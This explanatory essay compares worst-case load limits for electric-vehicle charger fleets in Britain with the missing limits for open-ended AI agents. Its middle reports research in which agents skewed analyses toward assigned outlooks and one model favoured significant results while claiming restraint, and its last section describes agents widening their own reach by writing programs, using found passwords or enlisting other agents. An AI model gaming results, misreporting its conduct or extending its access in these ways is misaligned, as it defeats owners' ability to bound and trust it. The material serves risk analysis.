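# Worst-case limits for device fleets and for open-ended AI agents

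## Device fleets, AI agents and what a worst case is

A worst-case limit is a ceiling on the total damage or disturbance that a group of machines could cause, whatever each machine does. Grid planners can state this limit in megawatts for a fleet of car chargers because they know the number of chargers and how much power each can draw. AI agents are programs in which a language model picks actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving money, and other software carries them out. It is much less clear what ceiling anyone could state for ten thousand agents, or in what unit.

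### Why many small devices matter to a grid

Britain's mains current alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency falls when customers use more power than generators supply and rises when they use less. *What is frequency?*, an explainer from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, gives the permitted band as 0.5 Hz either side of 50 and the operator's own target as 0.2 Hz either side. Control-room staff keep the frequency in range by asking power stations to raise or lower their output. A sudden fault can move the frequency too fast for that, so NESO also buys automatic reserves, including a service that responds within half a second.

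When reserves fall short, relays start to disconnect customers to save the rest of the system. The first of eight stages begins at 48.8 Hz, according to *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), written for the energy regulator Ofgem. The frequency fell to that level on 9 August 2019, after a short circuit on one overhead line caused a dip in voltage. Two large sources of power failed to ride through the dip, and many small generators also tripped. More than a million consumers lost power.

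Planners prepare for a list of such events, called contingencies. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007), from the North American reliability body NERC, defines a contingency as the unexpected failure or outage of a system component, such as a generator or a transmission line. In planning, the word usually means a severe event that the grid has to survive without cutting off customers' power, as it does here. The list also determines how much reserve to pay for. According to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, the operator sizes its backup power by the largest infeed, the largest single source feeding the grid at the time.

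A home charger draws only about 7 kilowatts (kW), a tiny fraction of a power station's output, but smart chargers take their timing from shared signals. Many start when a cheap tariff begins. Others follow instructions from an aggregator, a company that bundles thousands of small devices and sells their combined flexibility to the grid operator. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), by the engineering firm Sygensys, estimated that if just 2% of the chargers expected in 2035 switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts, a more severe event than the loss of supply in August 2019. The possible causes it listed include a tariff change, a software error at a car maker or an aggregator, and a malicious actor.

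Bell writes that, as he understands it, the effect of price-driven switching already shows up in recordings of the grid's frequency but does not yet require significant extra reserve. He recommends that the industry investigate it, and suggests small random delays on individual loads as one remedy.

### The parts of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) characterises an agent by its environment and its action space, the set of actions it can take there. A simple car charger has two actions, drawing power or not. Some models can also vary the rate or feed power back from the car's battery, but their action spaces are still small.

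*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment and a policy. The model only produces text. The tools are outside software that turns some of that text into effects, and the environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. The agent takes a sequence of actions that changes the environment's state.

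An AI agent turns text into actions through tool calls, as *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names an action and its arguments, such as a command to run. A separate program, the harness, checks the request against the permissions the user has granted, executes it and appends the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the agent gives a final answer. For example, an agent that handles refunds might look up an order, read the result, request a payment of £40, read the confirmation and write to the customer, with the model making a new choice at each step. *Inference After Coding Agents* notes that people now mostly reserve the word "agent" for systems like this, in which the model decides which actions to take and in what order.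 If a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance, people tend to call the system a workflow.

Products on the market fit this description. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only those that can do most of a task on their own, which in practice means they can write to a computer and choose tools.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an AI agent's policy as the strategy that determines its next action in any given context, where the context is the full history of the agent's computation so far. A charger also has a policy, such as "start when the cheap rate begins, stop when the battery is full", and an engineer can read it off the device's settings. Nobody can read an AI agent's policy that way, because it sits in the model's parameters and depends on everything in the context, including web pages and emails that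 strangers wrote. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a language model draws each word or word fragment by chance from a predicted distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions.

The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses one symbol for an agent's "action or tool space", but it is better to separate the two here. The tool set is a list that someone can print. The action space also includes every argument that each tool could take. For many agents it is open-ended, meaning that no one knows the largest effect an action could have.

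### The largest total loss

Suppose there are *n* machines, and machine *i* takes an action *aᵢ* from its own action space. Let *L* be the total loss that follows when the machines take the actions *a₁* to *aₙ* together. The worst case is

W = max L(a₁, …, aₙ),

where the maximum runs over every joint choice of actions.

Someone has to decide what *L* measures. On the grid it can be the sudden change in demand, in megawatts. Zhang and Jiang say that an AI agent harms its owner when the owner's utility is lower after the agent's actions than before, and the size of that drop can serve as a first measure of the loss. They observe that forwarding an email to an outside address may be harmless for one owner and a breach for another, depending on whom each owner trusts. This measure counts only the owner's loss, so harm to third parties has to be added separately.

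The maximum covers every joint choice, so it includes the case in which all the machines take their most damaging actions at the same moment. From here on, we assume full synchrony. Defining a worst case doesn't require explaining why the machines act alike.

An example with ten 7 kW chargers shows how W differs from the other figures people use. *L* is the load the chargers draw together in a given minute. In the first case, each charger is on for one minute in ten, independently of the others. In the second, each is still on for one minute in ten, but a shared tariff switches them all on together. In the third, a software error leaves every charger on all the time.

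| How the chargers switch | Expected load | 99th percentile | Worst case W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, one minute in ten | 7 kW | 28 kW | 70 kW |
| All together, one minute in ten | 7 kW | 70 kW | 70 kW |
| Always on | 70 kW | 70 kW | 70 kW |

The expected load, which is the probability-weighted average over all outcomes, is the same for the independent and synchronised chargers, although the synchronised ones are far harder on a grid. The 99th percentile, the level that the load exceeds at most 1% of the time, rises from 28 kW for the independent chargers to 70 kW for the synchronised ones. W is the same for both because it depends only on what the chargers can do.

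Researchers who build autonomous machines have argued over these measures for years. The review *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes two main paradigms, minimising the expected cost and guarding against the worst case. Expected cost is by far the most common choice, according to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), which also gives the objection that a passenger would take little comfort from hearing that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The objection seems right to us whenever one bad outcome is too large for many good ones to offset.

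A percentile has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond its cut-off are. Finance calls this measure value at risk, and *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (2021) defines it in the standard way, as the smallest loss level that the outcome has at most a chosen probability of exceeding. If the ten independent chargers had a fuse that blew at 50 kW, the 28 kW figure would not reflect that risk. Many analysts therefore prefer the average of the outcomes past the cut-off, which *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the "expectation of the tail". The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, made that switch for market risk in 2014.

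All of these measures except W need probabilities, which have to be estimated or assumed. If the chargers in the example run independently, they all run at once in one minute out of ten billion, or about once in 19,000 years. Someone who logged the load for a year would most likely see a peak of seven chargers, or 49 kW, and could mistake that for the maximum. Counting the chargers and reading their labels takes a few seconds and gives the actual maximum, 70 kW.

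Grid engineers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bell writes that risk could in principle be calculated as an expected loss, by multiplying the probability of each possible disturbance by its impact and adding up the results. He considers a full assessment extremely difficult for a system the size of Britain's. Operators instead follow security standards, which name the most credible events and require operators to limit their effects. The risk from other events is usually assumed to be small and left unexamined.

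### Why a bound that ignores behaviour is worth having

A policy-independent bound is a limit on total effect that holds whatever the devices or agents do. W is the tightest such bound. Any larger number is less useful but still valid, so a planner who cannot find W exactly can use an overestimate.

The attraction is that nobody has to predict behaviour. If the largest swing from a charger fleet is well below the reserve that NESO already holds for its largest infeed, the planner can leave the fleet alone for now. There is no need to forecast tariffs, drivers' habits or the next software update. (The comparison is a little generous, because a swing could coincide with the loss of a power station, and Bell notes that independent losses do sometimes fall too close together for the operator to recover in between.)

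Prediction is an especially poor basis for setting limits on AI agents, and Gunsilius and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. They reran another team's experiment in which 40 agents analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state, with half told to adopt a pro-immigration outlook and half an anti-immigration one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the analyses that passed a methods review found a significant effect in the direction of the assigned outlook. None did with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or with GPT-6-Luna, a model from a different company. Although the newer Claude model was an improvement, an estimate of losses fitted to the older one would have been wrong for it, and the next change may not be an improvement.

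An agent's account of its own conduct is not a safe guide either. In a separate test, also on immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search for striking results, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to settle on its chosen analysis when that analysis came out significant. Gunsilius and colleagues could measure this because they can reset an agent and replay it many times with the same model, tools and instructions. Replay is a good way to estimate typical behaviour, but it cannot establish a maximum, for the same reason that a year of logging cannot establish one for the chargers.

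There are arguments against planning for the worst case. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* rejects the worst-case value as too conservative, and *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* equates it with extreme risk aversion. Caution also costs money. Bell reviewed a proposal to lower the minimum inertia on the British grid. Inertia is the energy stored in spinning machines, which slows any change in frequency. NESO estimated that this reduction alone would save £96 million a year. A planner who held reserve against every charger in the country switching on at once would spend a great deal on an event that may never happen.

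Distinguishing between two maximums answers part of that objection. In the robotics papers, the maximum is mostly the worst outcome under a given plan, whereas W is the worst over all actions, planned or not. If a car park's controller lets only three of the ten chargers run at a time, the worst outcome under that rule is 21 kW. W is still 70 kW, and the lower figure is only as reliable as the controller. Which figure to plan for depends on how far the planner trusts the rule, and AI agents seldom have a rule that anyone can inspect.

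A finite W requires a complete description of what each machine can do and a loss for every combination of those actions. A charger's rating label provides most of this information.

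## How the largest load swing of a device fleet is computed

A fleet's load swing is the change in total demand when many devices switch together. To find the largest possible swing, a planner needs little more than each device's rated power, which is the most it is built to draw or supply. The planner subtracts each device's lowest possible demand from its highest and adds up the differences.

### Adding up the ratings

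Suppose device *i* can draw anything from a minimum *mᵢ* to a maximum *Mᵢ*. Between any two moments its demand can change by at most *Mᵢ* − *mᵢ*, whatever its owner or its software does. The change in the fleet's demand, ΔP, is the sum of the individual changes, so

|ΔP| ≤ (M₁ − m₁) + (M₂ − m₂) + … + (Mₙ − mₙ).

A charger that can only draw power has a minimum of zero, so a 7 kW model can swing by 7 kW. A heat pump that runs anywhere between off and 3 kW can swing by 3 kW. A 7 kW charger that can also discharge the car's battery, known as a vehicle-to-grid (V2G) charger, has a minimum of −7 kW, so Sygensys treats the switch from full charging to full discharging as a 14 kW step. Ten of these V2G chargers can therefore swing by 140 kW, compared with 70 kW for ten that only draw power.

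The sum of the device ratings is the exact worst case, because a fleet reaches it if every device jumps from its minimum to its maximum at the same moment. Finding it doesn't require a search, even though twelve million chargers that are either on or off have 2 to the power of 12 million joint settings. The total load is a plain sum and no charger's setting restricts another's, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. If something does restrict the chargers, such as a shared fuse, the sum of ratings is still an upper limit, but the true maximum may be lower.

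A planner who knows what the fleet is doing right now can calculate a tighter limit on the swing. If chargers are drawing 20 GW and none can discharge, demand can drop by at most 20 GW, however many other chargers are idle. Operators seldom know what the fleet is doing. Sygensys expected them to have little or no live data on V2G output, even though that output might exceed 10 GW by 2035.

The sum limits the size of the swing but not its speed. According to Sygensys, a V2G charger could go from full charge to full discharge in less than 20 milliseconds, the length of one mains cycle. A pumped-storage hydro plant needs about 16 seconds for the same reversal.

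### From the ceiling to a figure planners can use

The Sygensys estimate for 2035 starts from a forecast of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles, with a 7 kW charger for each, and assumes that 2% of the chargers switch on together. If all of them switched on together, the same inputs would give the largest possible swing, 84 to 182 GW.

| | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 12 million | 26 million |
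| 2% of chargers switch on | 1.68 GW | 3.64 GW |
| All chargers switch on | 84 GW | 182 GW |
| All switch from discharging to charging | 168 GW | 364 GW |

No reserve could cover even the smallest of the ceilings, 84 GW. That is more than fifty times the 1.6 GW that each of the two reactors planned for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station will supply. Britain's entire demand stayed below 50 GW on the November 2021 days that Sygensys plotted.

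The local network would also fail long before demand reached 84 GW. Sygensys describes a typical neighbourhood substation as serving about 100 houses and designed for a peak of 2 kW per house. If all 100 ran a 7 kW charger, the chargers alone would draw 700 kW through equipment sized for about 200 kW. Demand cannot exceed 84 GW, so the figure is still a valid upper limit, but planning for it would mean rebuilding the grid to handle a load that the existing grid could not supply.

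Planners get a usable figure by multiplying the sum of the ratings by a coincidence factor, which is a group's highest combined demand divided by the sum of its members' individual peaks. If a hundred 7 kW chargers never draw more than 350 kW together, the factor is 350/700, or 0.5. Sygensys gives roughly this value for home chargers on local networks, 3.5 kW for each 7 kW charger. The factor is much lower for the whole country. Sygensys calculated that national forecasts for 2035 imply that only 10 to 12% of vehicles charge at the peak if nobody manages the charging.

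Part of the difference comes from group size. If each charger has an 11% chance of being on, independently of the others, then in a group of 100, 19 or fewer would be running 99% of the time. In a group of a million, the number would stay close to 110,000 because the chance variations cancel out. A factor of 0.5 for one street is still far above 0.19, presumably because neighbours get home at similar times and a planner sizing a cable wants a margin.

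Low coincidence factors depend on devices drawing power independently of one another, and shared control makes them less independent. Sygensys puts common behaviour that reduces the diversity of load first among the causes of the new risk. A coincidence factor that engineers measured when people plugged in at random is a poor guide once half of them follow the same cheap-rate signal.

Another problem with using a coincidence factor for a load swing is that it measures how many devices are on at once, while a frequency disturbance depends on how many change at once. Sygensys counts a change as a step if it takes ten seconds or less. Chargers that start one by one through the evening can reach a high combined demand without causing a step. Demand from a fleet that adds little to the evening peak could jump by several gigawatts at half past midnight, when a cheap rate begins. The 2% in the Sygensys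 estimate is the share that switches together.

Sygensys offers the 2% as an illustration and does not derive it. The number of vehicles, by contrast, comes from published scenarios by National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, and the 7 kW comes from equipment that people can buy and test. Sygensys warns that some scenarios in its report are extreme cases chosen to show the range of conceivable outcomes, and that its findings may not reflect the views of the grid operator or other contributors.

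Elsewhere the same report uses other shares. If 8% of a 20 GW charging load stopped at once, demand would fall by as much as the output of one Hinkley Point C reactor. If half of the vehicles waiting to charge started at one tariff change, demand would rise by 10 GW. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the shares are assumed. The 50-fold reduction in the ceiling, from 84 GW to 1.68 GW, depends entirely on a share that nobody has measured.

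The share of devices assumed to switch together could be better supported, because most of the causes that Sygensys lists act on a group that someone could count. A tariff change affects the customers on that tariff, and a faulty instruction from an aggregator reaches that aggregator's devices. If the largest such group held 500,000 chargers, the planner would plan for 3.5 GW and could justify that figure from contract lists. The figure would still not account for two groups that switched together by accident.

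### How fast the frequency would move

The grid's inertia determines how quickly a swing moves the frequency. A machine with moment of inertia *J* turning at speed ω stores kinetic energy E = ½Jω². When demand suddenly exceeds supply by ΔP, the machines make up the difference by slowing down, so their energy falls at the rate ΔP. Differentiating E gives dE/dt = 2E × (dω/dt)/ω. Frequency is proportional to the speed of rotation, so the initial rate of change is

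df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is 50 Hz and E is the total stored energy of all the connected machines.

Britain's stored energy changes from hour to hour with the mix of power stations running. The table uses assumed round values of 120 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) for an hour with low inertia and 200 GW·s for an hour with higher inertia. At 100 GW·s, every rate in the middle column would be a fifth higher.

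| Sudden shortfall | Initial fall at 120 GW·s | Initial fall at 200 GW·s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 GW, one Hinkley Point C reactor trips | 0.33 Hz per second | 0.20 Hz per second |
| 1.68 GW, 2% of 12 million chargers start | 0.35 Hz per second | 0.21 Hz per second |
| 3.64 GW, 2% of 26 million chargers start | 0.76 Hz per second | 0.46 Hz per second |
| 5.24 GW, the 3.64 GW step and the reactor trip together | 1.09 Hz per second | 0.66 Hz per second |

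In the low forecast, the chargers are about as bad as losing a large reactor, which planners already prepare for. The high forecast is more than twice as severe. The frequency would fall at 0.76 Hz per second and, with nothing responding, would take about 1.6 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, where automatic disconnection of customers begins. Britain has reserves that act faster than that. When Sygensys wrote, the operator's fastest service had to deliver in full within one second. But the operator would have to keep about 3.6 GW of such reserve ready at every half-hour boundary where a tariff might change.

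The last row matters because many small generators have protection that disconnects them when the frequency changes too fast, on the assumption that they have been cut off from the main grid. Sygensys gives the revised limit for this protection as 1 Hz per second. With 120 GW·s of stored energy, a shortfall of 4.8 GW reaches that limit, and the chargers and the reactor would then start to cause other generators to disconnect.

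### What a random delay changes

Spreading the start times is the cheapest way to reduce a step in load. Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires each charge point it covers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charge point must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds.

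In the low forecast, if 240,000 chargers start over 600 seconds, about 400 start each second. Demand then rises by 2.8 MW per second instead of jumping by 1.68 GW at once. The number starting in any one second would typically vary by about 20 chargers either way, or 0.14 MW, so the ramp would be very smooth. Over 1,800 seconds, the rate falls to 0.93 MW per second. In the high forecast, demand rises by 6.1 MW per second over 600 seconds and by 2.0 MW per second over 1,800 seconds.

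Fast ramps can also disturb the grid's frequency. Sygensys cites an occasion when three interconnectors, the cables that carry power between Britain and its neighbours, changed their flows together by a total of about 2 GW, at up to 275 MW per minute, and the frequency moved just outside its operational limits. With a 600-second delay, the low forecast gives a gentler ramp of 168 MW per minute and the high forecast a steeper one of 364 MW per minute. A delay of 1,800 seconds would reduce the high forecast's ramp to 121 MW per minute. If the 20 GW of vehicles that might want to charge at the peak all waited for the same cheap rate, the ramp would be 2 GW per minute for ten minutes, which Sygensys considers far beyond what operators could manage in 2022.

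A delay does not change the sum of ratings, and the whole 1.68 GW is running ten minutes after the cheap rate begins. The delay gives generators more time to follow the load, but only if the software works correctly. The regulations let the owner cancel the delay each time, and they switch it off for chargers that are providing fast balancing services to the grid, which need an immediate response. They also require that the maximum delay can be raised or lowered over a communications network. An intruder who controlled that channel could presumably shorten the delay for every charger it reached.

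Sygensys identifies two more gaps in the random delay. Some drivers set the charging time in the car, which bypasses the charge point's delay, and a charge point cannot stop a car from ceasing to draw power. The regulations also allow chargers that lose their communications link to default to charging immediately, so an internet outage could undo part of the benefit of smart control. The random delay is therefore a good defence against load swings caused by a popular tariff, but a weak one against a deliberate attack. A planner who wants a figure that holds whatever the software does has to leave the delay out of the calculation.

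### The same sum in British law

The British government plans to use the sum of device ratings to decide which companies it regulates. *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), covers companies that remotely control energy smart appliances: electric vehicles and their chargers, electric heating, batteries and the software that pools them. A company that can control 300 MW or more would have to meet the cyber security duties that already apply to essential services such as power networks.

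The company has to add up the maximum capacity of every such appliance it controls in Great Britain, regardless of how it normally uses them. *Large load controllers*, a UK government factsheet on the legislation, specifies that the company must use the capacity the manufacturer states. DESNZ acknowledges that some companies control less in practice than their appliances' combined capacity, and defends the choice as a uniform method that reflects the potential effect on the grid. DESNZ gives the example of 6,000 public charge points rated at 50 kW, which total 300 MW. Reaching the same total with 7 kW home chargers would take about 43,000 of them.

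At 120 GW·s of inertia, a 300 MW step changes the grid frequency by only 0.06 Hz per second. But DESNZ says it set the threshold, in consultation with NESO, by considering what a compromised controller could do when the grid is already vulnerable. The factsheet gives a hypothetical example in which malware disables a company managing 500 MW on a difficult day and demand drops suddenly.

The threshold applies to each company separately, so it doesn't limit the total. A government impact assessment, based on market analysis from 2023, estimated in its central case that 11 companies would be above the threshold in the first year. Together they would control at least 3.3 GW. If regulators count a V2G charger's 7 kW only once, a company with 299 MW of these chargers would stay below the threshold but could still swing demand by 598 MW.

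The plan does not cover some causes of synchronised switching. Sygensys lists faulty firmware updates and tariff steps as causes, but DESNZ excludes manufacturers that only send firmware updates and platforms that only send out tariff data. DESNZ does expect regulated companies to manage risks from their suppliers, which gives some indirect cover for equipment the companies control, but none for chargers that simply follow a price.

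The legal basis was almost complete in late 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring load control under the existing rules, entered Parliament in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 MPs voted on whether to reject one of the Lords' changes, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) on Ayes and Noes, a website that tracks parliamentary votes. Once the two Houses agree on the final text, the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become law. DESNZ had forecast Royal Assent for spring 2027, with the law in force around that autumn and companies fully meeting the security standard by the end of 2029. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee thought the Bill fell short of the necessary security standards.

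A separate licence will cover companies that control less than 300 MW in homes and small businesses. According to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), the government intended to lay the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026, open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory from March 2028. Under Ofgem's August 2026 decision, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, Ofgem can revoke a licence as a last resort if the holder breaches the cyber security rules. It will also grant a licence automatically if it has not processed the application within a set period, initially nine months.

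DESNZ is pursuing an exemption for companies that shift customers' demand only for the customers' own benefit and sell no services to the grid or the wholesale market. The exemption may be sensible consumer regulation, but 40,000 chargers switching on together put the same load on the grid whether they do so to save their owners money or for a fee.

### Four premises and where they fail

The sum of the devices' ratings is a reliable upper limit if planners know how many devices there are, each rating is fixed, a single unit measures everything that matters, and the devices' effects add together. All four conditions are approximately true of chargers, but each fails in some cases.

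The first premise of the calculation is the number of devices. Installers are supposed to notify the local network company when they fit a charger or solar panels, but many have not. Sygensys reports that Western Power Distribution, a network company, compared its own records with the solar installations registered for a government subsidy, and only about 60% matched. If chargers were as badly recorded, 1 GW of registered chargers could mean about 1.7 GW installed. The DESNZ plan would help because it obliges companies to keep a running total of the appliances they control. An uncertain count is easy to allow for, since it can be rounded up.

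A charger's rating is harder to change than the rest of its behaviour. Sygensys expects some owners to fit defeat devices or alter their charger's software to escape unpopular controls, and it thinks enforcement will be very difficult with tens of millions of vehicles. Altered software can remove a random delay or ignore a schedule, but it does not enlarge the cable or the power electronics, so the sum of ratings is unaffected.

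The exception is vehicle-to-grid (V2G) charging, which lets a car feed power back to the grid. Sygensys reports that adding it to a car mostly means changing the control software, with little extra hardware. An update could therefore double a fleet's largest swing from 7 kW to 14 kW per vehicle, while the label would still read 7 kW. A cautious planner would already count 14 kW for every car whose hardware could run in reverse.

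Cruder limits stay valid for longer. The main fuse in a British home is rated at no more than 100 amps, or about 23 kW. Counting each of 12 million homes at 23 kW gives a limit of 276 GW for power drawn, more than three times the 84 GW from the charger labels. The higher limit mainly protects against mistakes about what people have plugged in.

### One unit does not cover six risks

The third premise is that a planner can measure everything of interest in megawatts. Sygensys divides the threat from chargers into six risks, and the sum of the chargers' ratings gives a much better upper limit for some than for others.

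| Risk | What the sum of ratings limits |
|---|---|
| Step: many chargers switch within seconds | The size of the step |
| Ramp: many chargers switch within minutes | The total change, but not its speed |
| Oscillation: a group switches on and off repeatedly | Each swing, but not the build-up |
| Degraded stability: loads no longer ease off when voltage or frequency falls | Nothing |
| Weaker emergency cuts in demand | Nothing |
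| Erratic restart after a blackout | The demand when power returns |

Repeated switching is the clearest failure. Sygensys reports that a few early users of smart charging had two control systems that conflicted. The aggregator signalled the charger to start, the home's energy management system stopped it to avoid overloading the supply, and the cycle began again. Sygensys says the same conflict could produce gigawatt oscillations over a wide area.

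Each swing in such an oscillation stays within the ceiling, but the grid's response can grow from one swing to the next if the rhythm matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. In the simplest oscillator, with 5% of the damping needed to stop it swinging at all, a push repeated at the natural frequency moves the system ten times as far as the same push held steady. Old-fashioned heaters and motors supply some of the grid's damping because they draw less power when voltage or frequency falls. Chargers draw roughly constant power, so replacing heaters and motors with chargers also removes damping.

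Car chargers also weaken the grid's emergency measures. In a shortage, the operator can have voltages lowered slightly to cut demand, and under the grid's rules, a 2% drop in voltage is assumed to save 1.5% of power. Chargers would barely respond because they draw constant power. Disconnecting whole districts also saves less when cars there are feeding power back, because it removes their supply along with the demand. Both effects are separate from the load swing and would not appear in a table of ratings.

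When power returns after a long cut, the ceiling stays valid but the coincidence factor fails. Cars that have gone without charging for a day all start charging at once, while cold houses also draw power for heating. Sygensys cites an estimate that demand after such a cut can exceed twice its normal peak, and expects that the large batteries in future cars could sustain this demand for many hours. A local network sized for one car in ten charging would then be far too small.

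### Effects that do not add

The fourth premise, that effects add, holds for the chargers' own demand but not for the whole disturbance, because other equipment reacts. Sygensys tested one combination of car, charge point and communications equipment. The charge point stopped when the voltage strayed more than 12% from 230 volts for over five seconds, and also after an interruption of a tenth of a second. Both times, someone had to reset it by hand. Sygensys cautions that this was a single test and that other systems could behave very differently. Still, the result shows how a voltage dip could switch off many chargers of the same model at once without anyone sending a signal.

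This kind of switching stays within the sum of ratings, since the chargers cannot shed more than they were drawing, but it coincides with whatever caused the dip. Sygensys describes how one disconnection could then lead to the next. Regulations allow chargers to disconnect once the voltage is more than 10% above normal, whereas small generators stay connected until it is 14% above. If a fault pushes the voltage up, some chargers disconnect, the lost demand pushes the voltage higher, and more chargers disconnect while the generators keep running.

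Low voltage has the opposite effect. Small generators must disconnect after 2.5 seconds if the voltage falls to 80% of normal or below, and stay off for at least 20 seconds. Common chargers may keep drawing power down to 70%, so the grid can temporarily lose local supply while demand remains.

Solar farms have already had an accident of this sort. In May 2021 a surge arrestor failed at a power plant in Texas. Protective equipment cleared the fault within three mains cycles (a twentieth of a second), but solar output then fell by more than 1,100 MW, at sites up to 200 miles away. Sygensys includes the case because the control software in solar inverters has much in common with what V2G chargers will use.

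The real disturbance is the fleet's own swing plus everything that swing triggers in other equipment. The sum of ratings limits only the fleet's own swing. A planner could add the rating of every generator and load that might trip, but the total would soon cover the whole national system. That is a correct worst case, since a cascade can black out a country, but it does not help in deciding how much reserve to buy. Operators deal with the triggered effects by simulation and by testing how equipment rides through faults. They also use judgement to choose a list of severe events to plan for.

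The largest swing in a charger fleet's load can be calculated in megawatts from the chargers' labels, but the harm it could cause has no computed limit. That harm depends on whose supply fails, for how long, and what they were using it for. According to the Ofgem report that Sygensys quotes, other services failed in the August 2019 power cut because of their operators' own safety systems or faulty back-up power, and more than 500 rail services were disrupted.

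## What makes an AI agent's set of actions open-ended

AI agents have no equivalent of a charger's rated power. An agent can do many more things than a charger can, but that has little to do with why agents lack one.

### Why the number of actions matters so little

A charger with a smooth dial that its owner can turn to any point between 0 and 7 kW has infinitely many settings, but its largest swing is 7 kW. Power rises steadily as the dial turns, so the maximum must be at the end of the dial, and nobody has to test every setting to find it.

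A language model can produce only a finite number of texts of a given length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it can produce 100,000 to the power of 1,000, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different texts of 1,000 tokens. In any situation, one of them must have the worst effect, so a maximum exists. But no one can find it by trying them all, because there are far more texts than atoms in the observable universe (around 10⁸⁰), and trying the worst text would cause the damage.

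The texts an agent can write have no order in which their effects steadily grow, so you can't find the worst case by checking the highest setting, as you can with a dial. A command that deletes a folder of temporary files can differ by a few characters from one that deletes everything on the disk.

Even an agent with very few possible actions can have no maximum loss. For example, a trading program might be able only to do nothing or to sell 100 borrowed shares at £50 each and buy them back later. If the price has risen to £500 by then, the owner loses £45,000. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no maximum share price.

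Conversely, the surrounding software can limit the effects of a model's text. Suppose that the software only checks whether the text contains the word "spam" and files an email in one of two folders accordingly. The model can still write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, but the worst result is an email in the wrong folder.

An action space is open-ended when no one knows the largest effect its actions could have, whether it contains two actions or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Whether a space is open-ended can depend on how loss is measured, because an agent may have a known maximum loss in pounds but no known maximum for damage to someone's reputation. It also depends on what people know, so a better description of the tools can turn an open-ended action space into a bounded one.

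Someone can always name a worst-case figure that is certainly large enough, such as the value of everything on Earth, just as the grid planner could have named the whole national demand. The definition excludes such figures because they are the same for every agent.

### Five features that remove the maximum

Three hypothetical agents help show when an agent no longer has a worst-case limit. A search agent can query a search engine, open the pages it finds and write an answer for its user, but it cannot log in or fill in forms. A trading bot can place a single order for up to 100 shares in one company, at no more than £50 each, using money already in the account. An email assistant can read its owner's whole mailbox and send messages to any address.

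In the trading bot's worst case, it buys 100 shares at £50, the company collapses, and the owner loses £5,000 plus dealing fees. This bound holds whatever policy the bot follows, as does the 7 kW limit on a charger's label.

| Feature | Search agent | Trading bot | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | No | No | Partly |
| Steps whose effects do not add | Slightly | No | Yes |
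| Actions that create further actions | No | No | Yes |
| Effects that pass through people | Yes | Negligible | Yes |
| Harms with no common unit | Yes | No | Yes |

General-purpose tools are the most visible of these features. A shell runs whatever command it receives, and a browser can operate almost any website, yet each is a single entry in a list of tools. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident lists the tools the company meant its test agents to have, which included a shell, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software. Those four tools cover most of what a person can do at a computer.

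A refund tool is much narrower. It takes an order number and an amount, and anyone can see what the largest amount would do. An email tool also takes only two inputs, an address and a message, but the message can ask the recipient for anything. The search agent's tool is narrow as long as the read-only rule holds, but even reading can have effects. Each query goes to the search company, so a query about the user's illness discloses it.

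Long sequences of actions have no maximum loss when the combined effect of several steps is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an office agent can edit suppliers' bank details and pay invoices. A wrong edit alone loses the firm no money, and neither does paying an invoice that the firm really owes. If the agent makes the wrong edit and then pays a £20,000 invoice, the firm loses £20,000. In the reverse order it loses nothing. Adding up the maximum losses worked for chargers, but here each step has a maximum loss of zero when taken alone, so the sum is zero even though the firm can lose £20,000.

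Testing every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. An agent with 20 kinds of action has 400 ordered pairs of them, few enough to test, but about ten trillion sequences of ten. The trading bot avoids this problem because it takes only one step. The search agent nearly avoids it because its reading changes nothing outside the agent, but it can still combine scattered public facts about a person's job, gym and children's school into a profile that a stalker could use.

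Some of an agent's actions also enlarge its action space. A charger's hardware, by contrast, fixes what it can do, and even a vehicle-to-grid update only doubles its swing. An agent that writes a program adds everything the program does, perhaps long after the agent has stopped. It can also add whatever a password it finds gives access to, or the tools of another agent it enlists. Once it enlists other agents, *n*, the number of machines in the formula for the worst case, is no longer fixed. Even the email assistant can expand its action space in these ways, because many online services will open an account for anyone with a working email address, and some of its recipients will have AI assistants that act on the messages they read.

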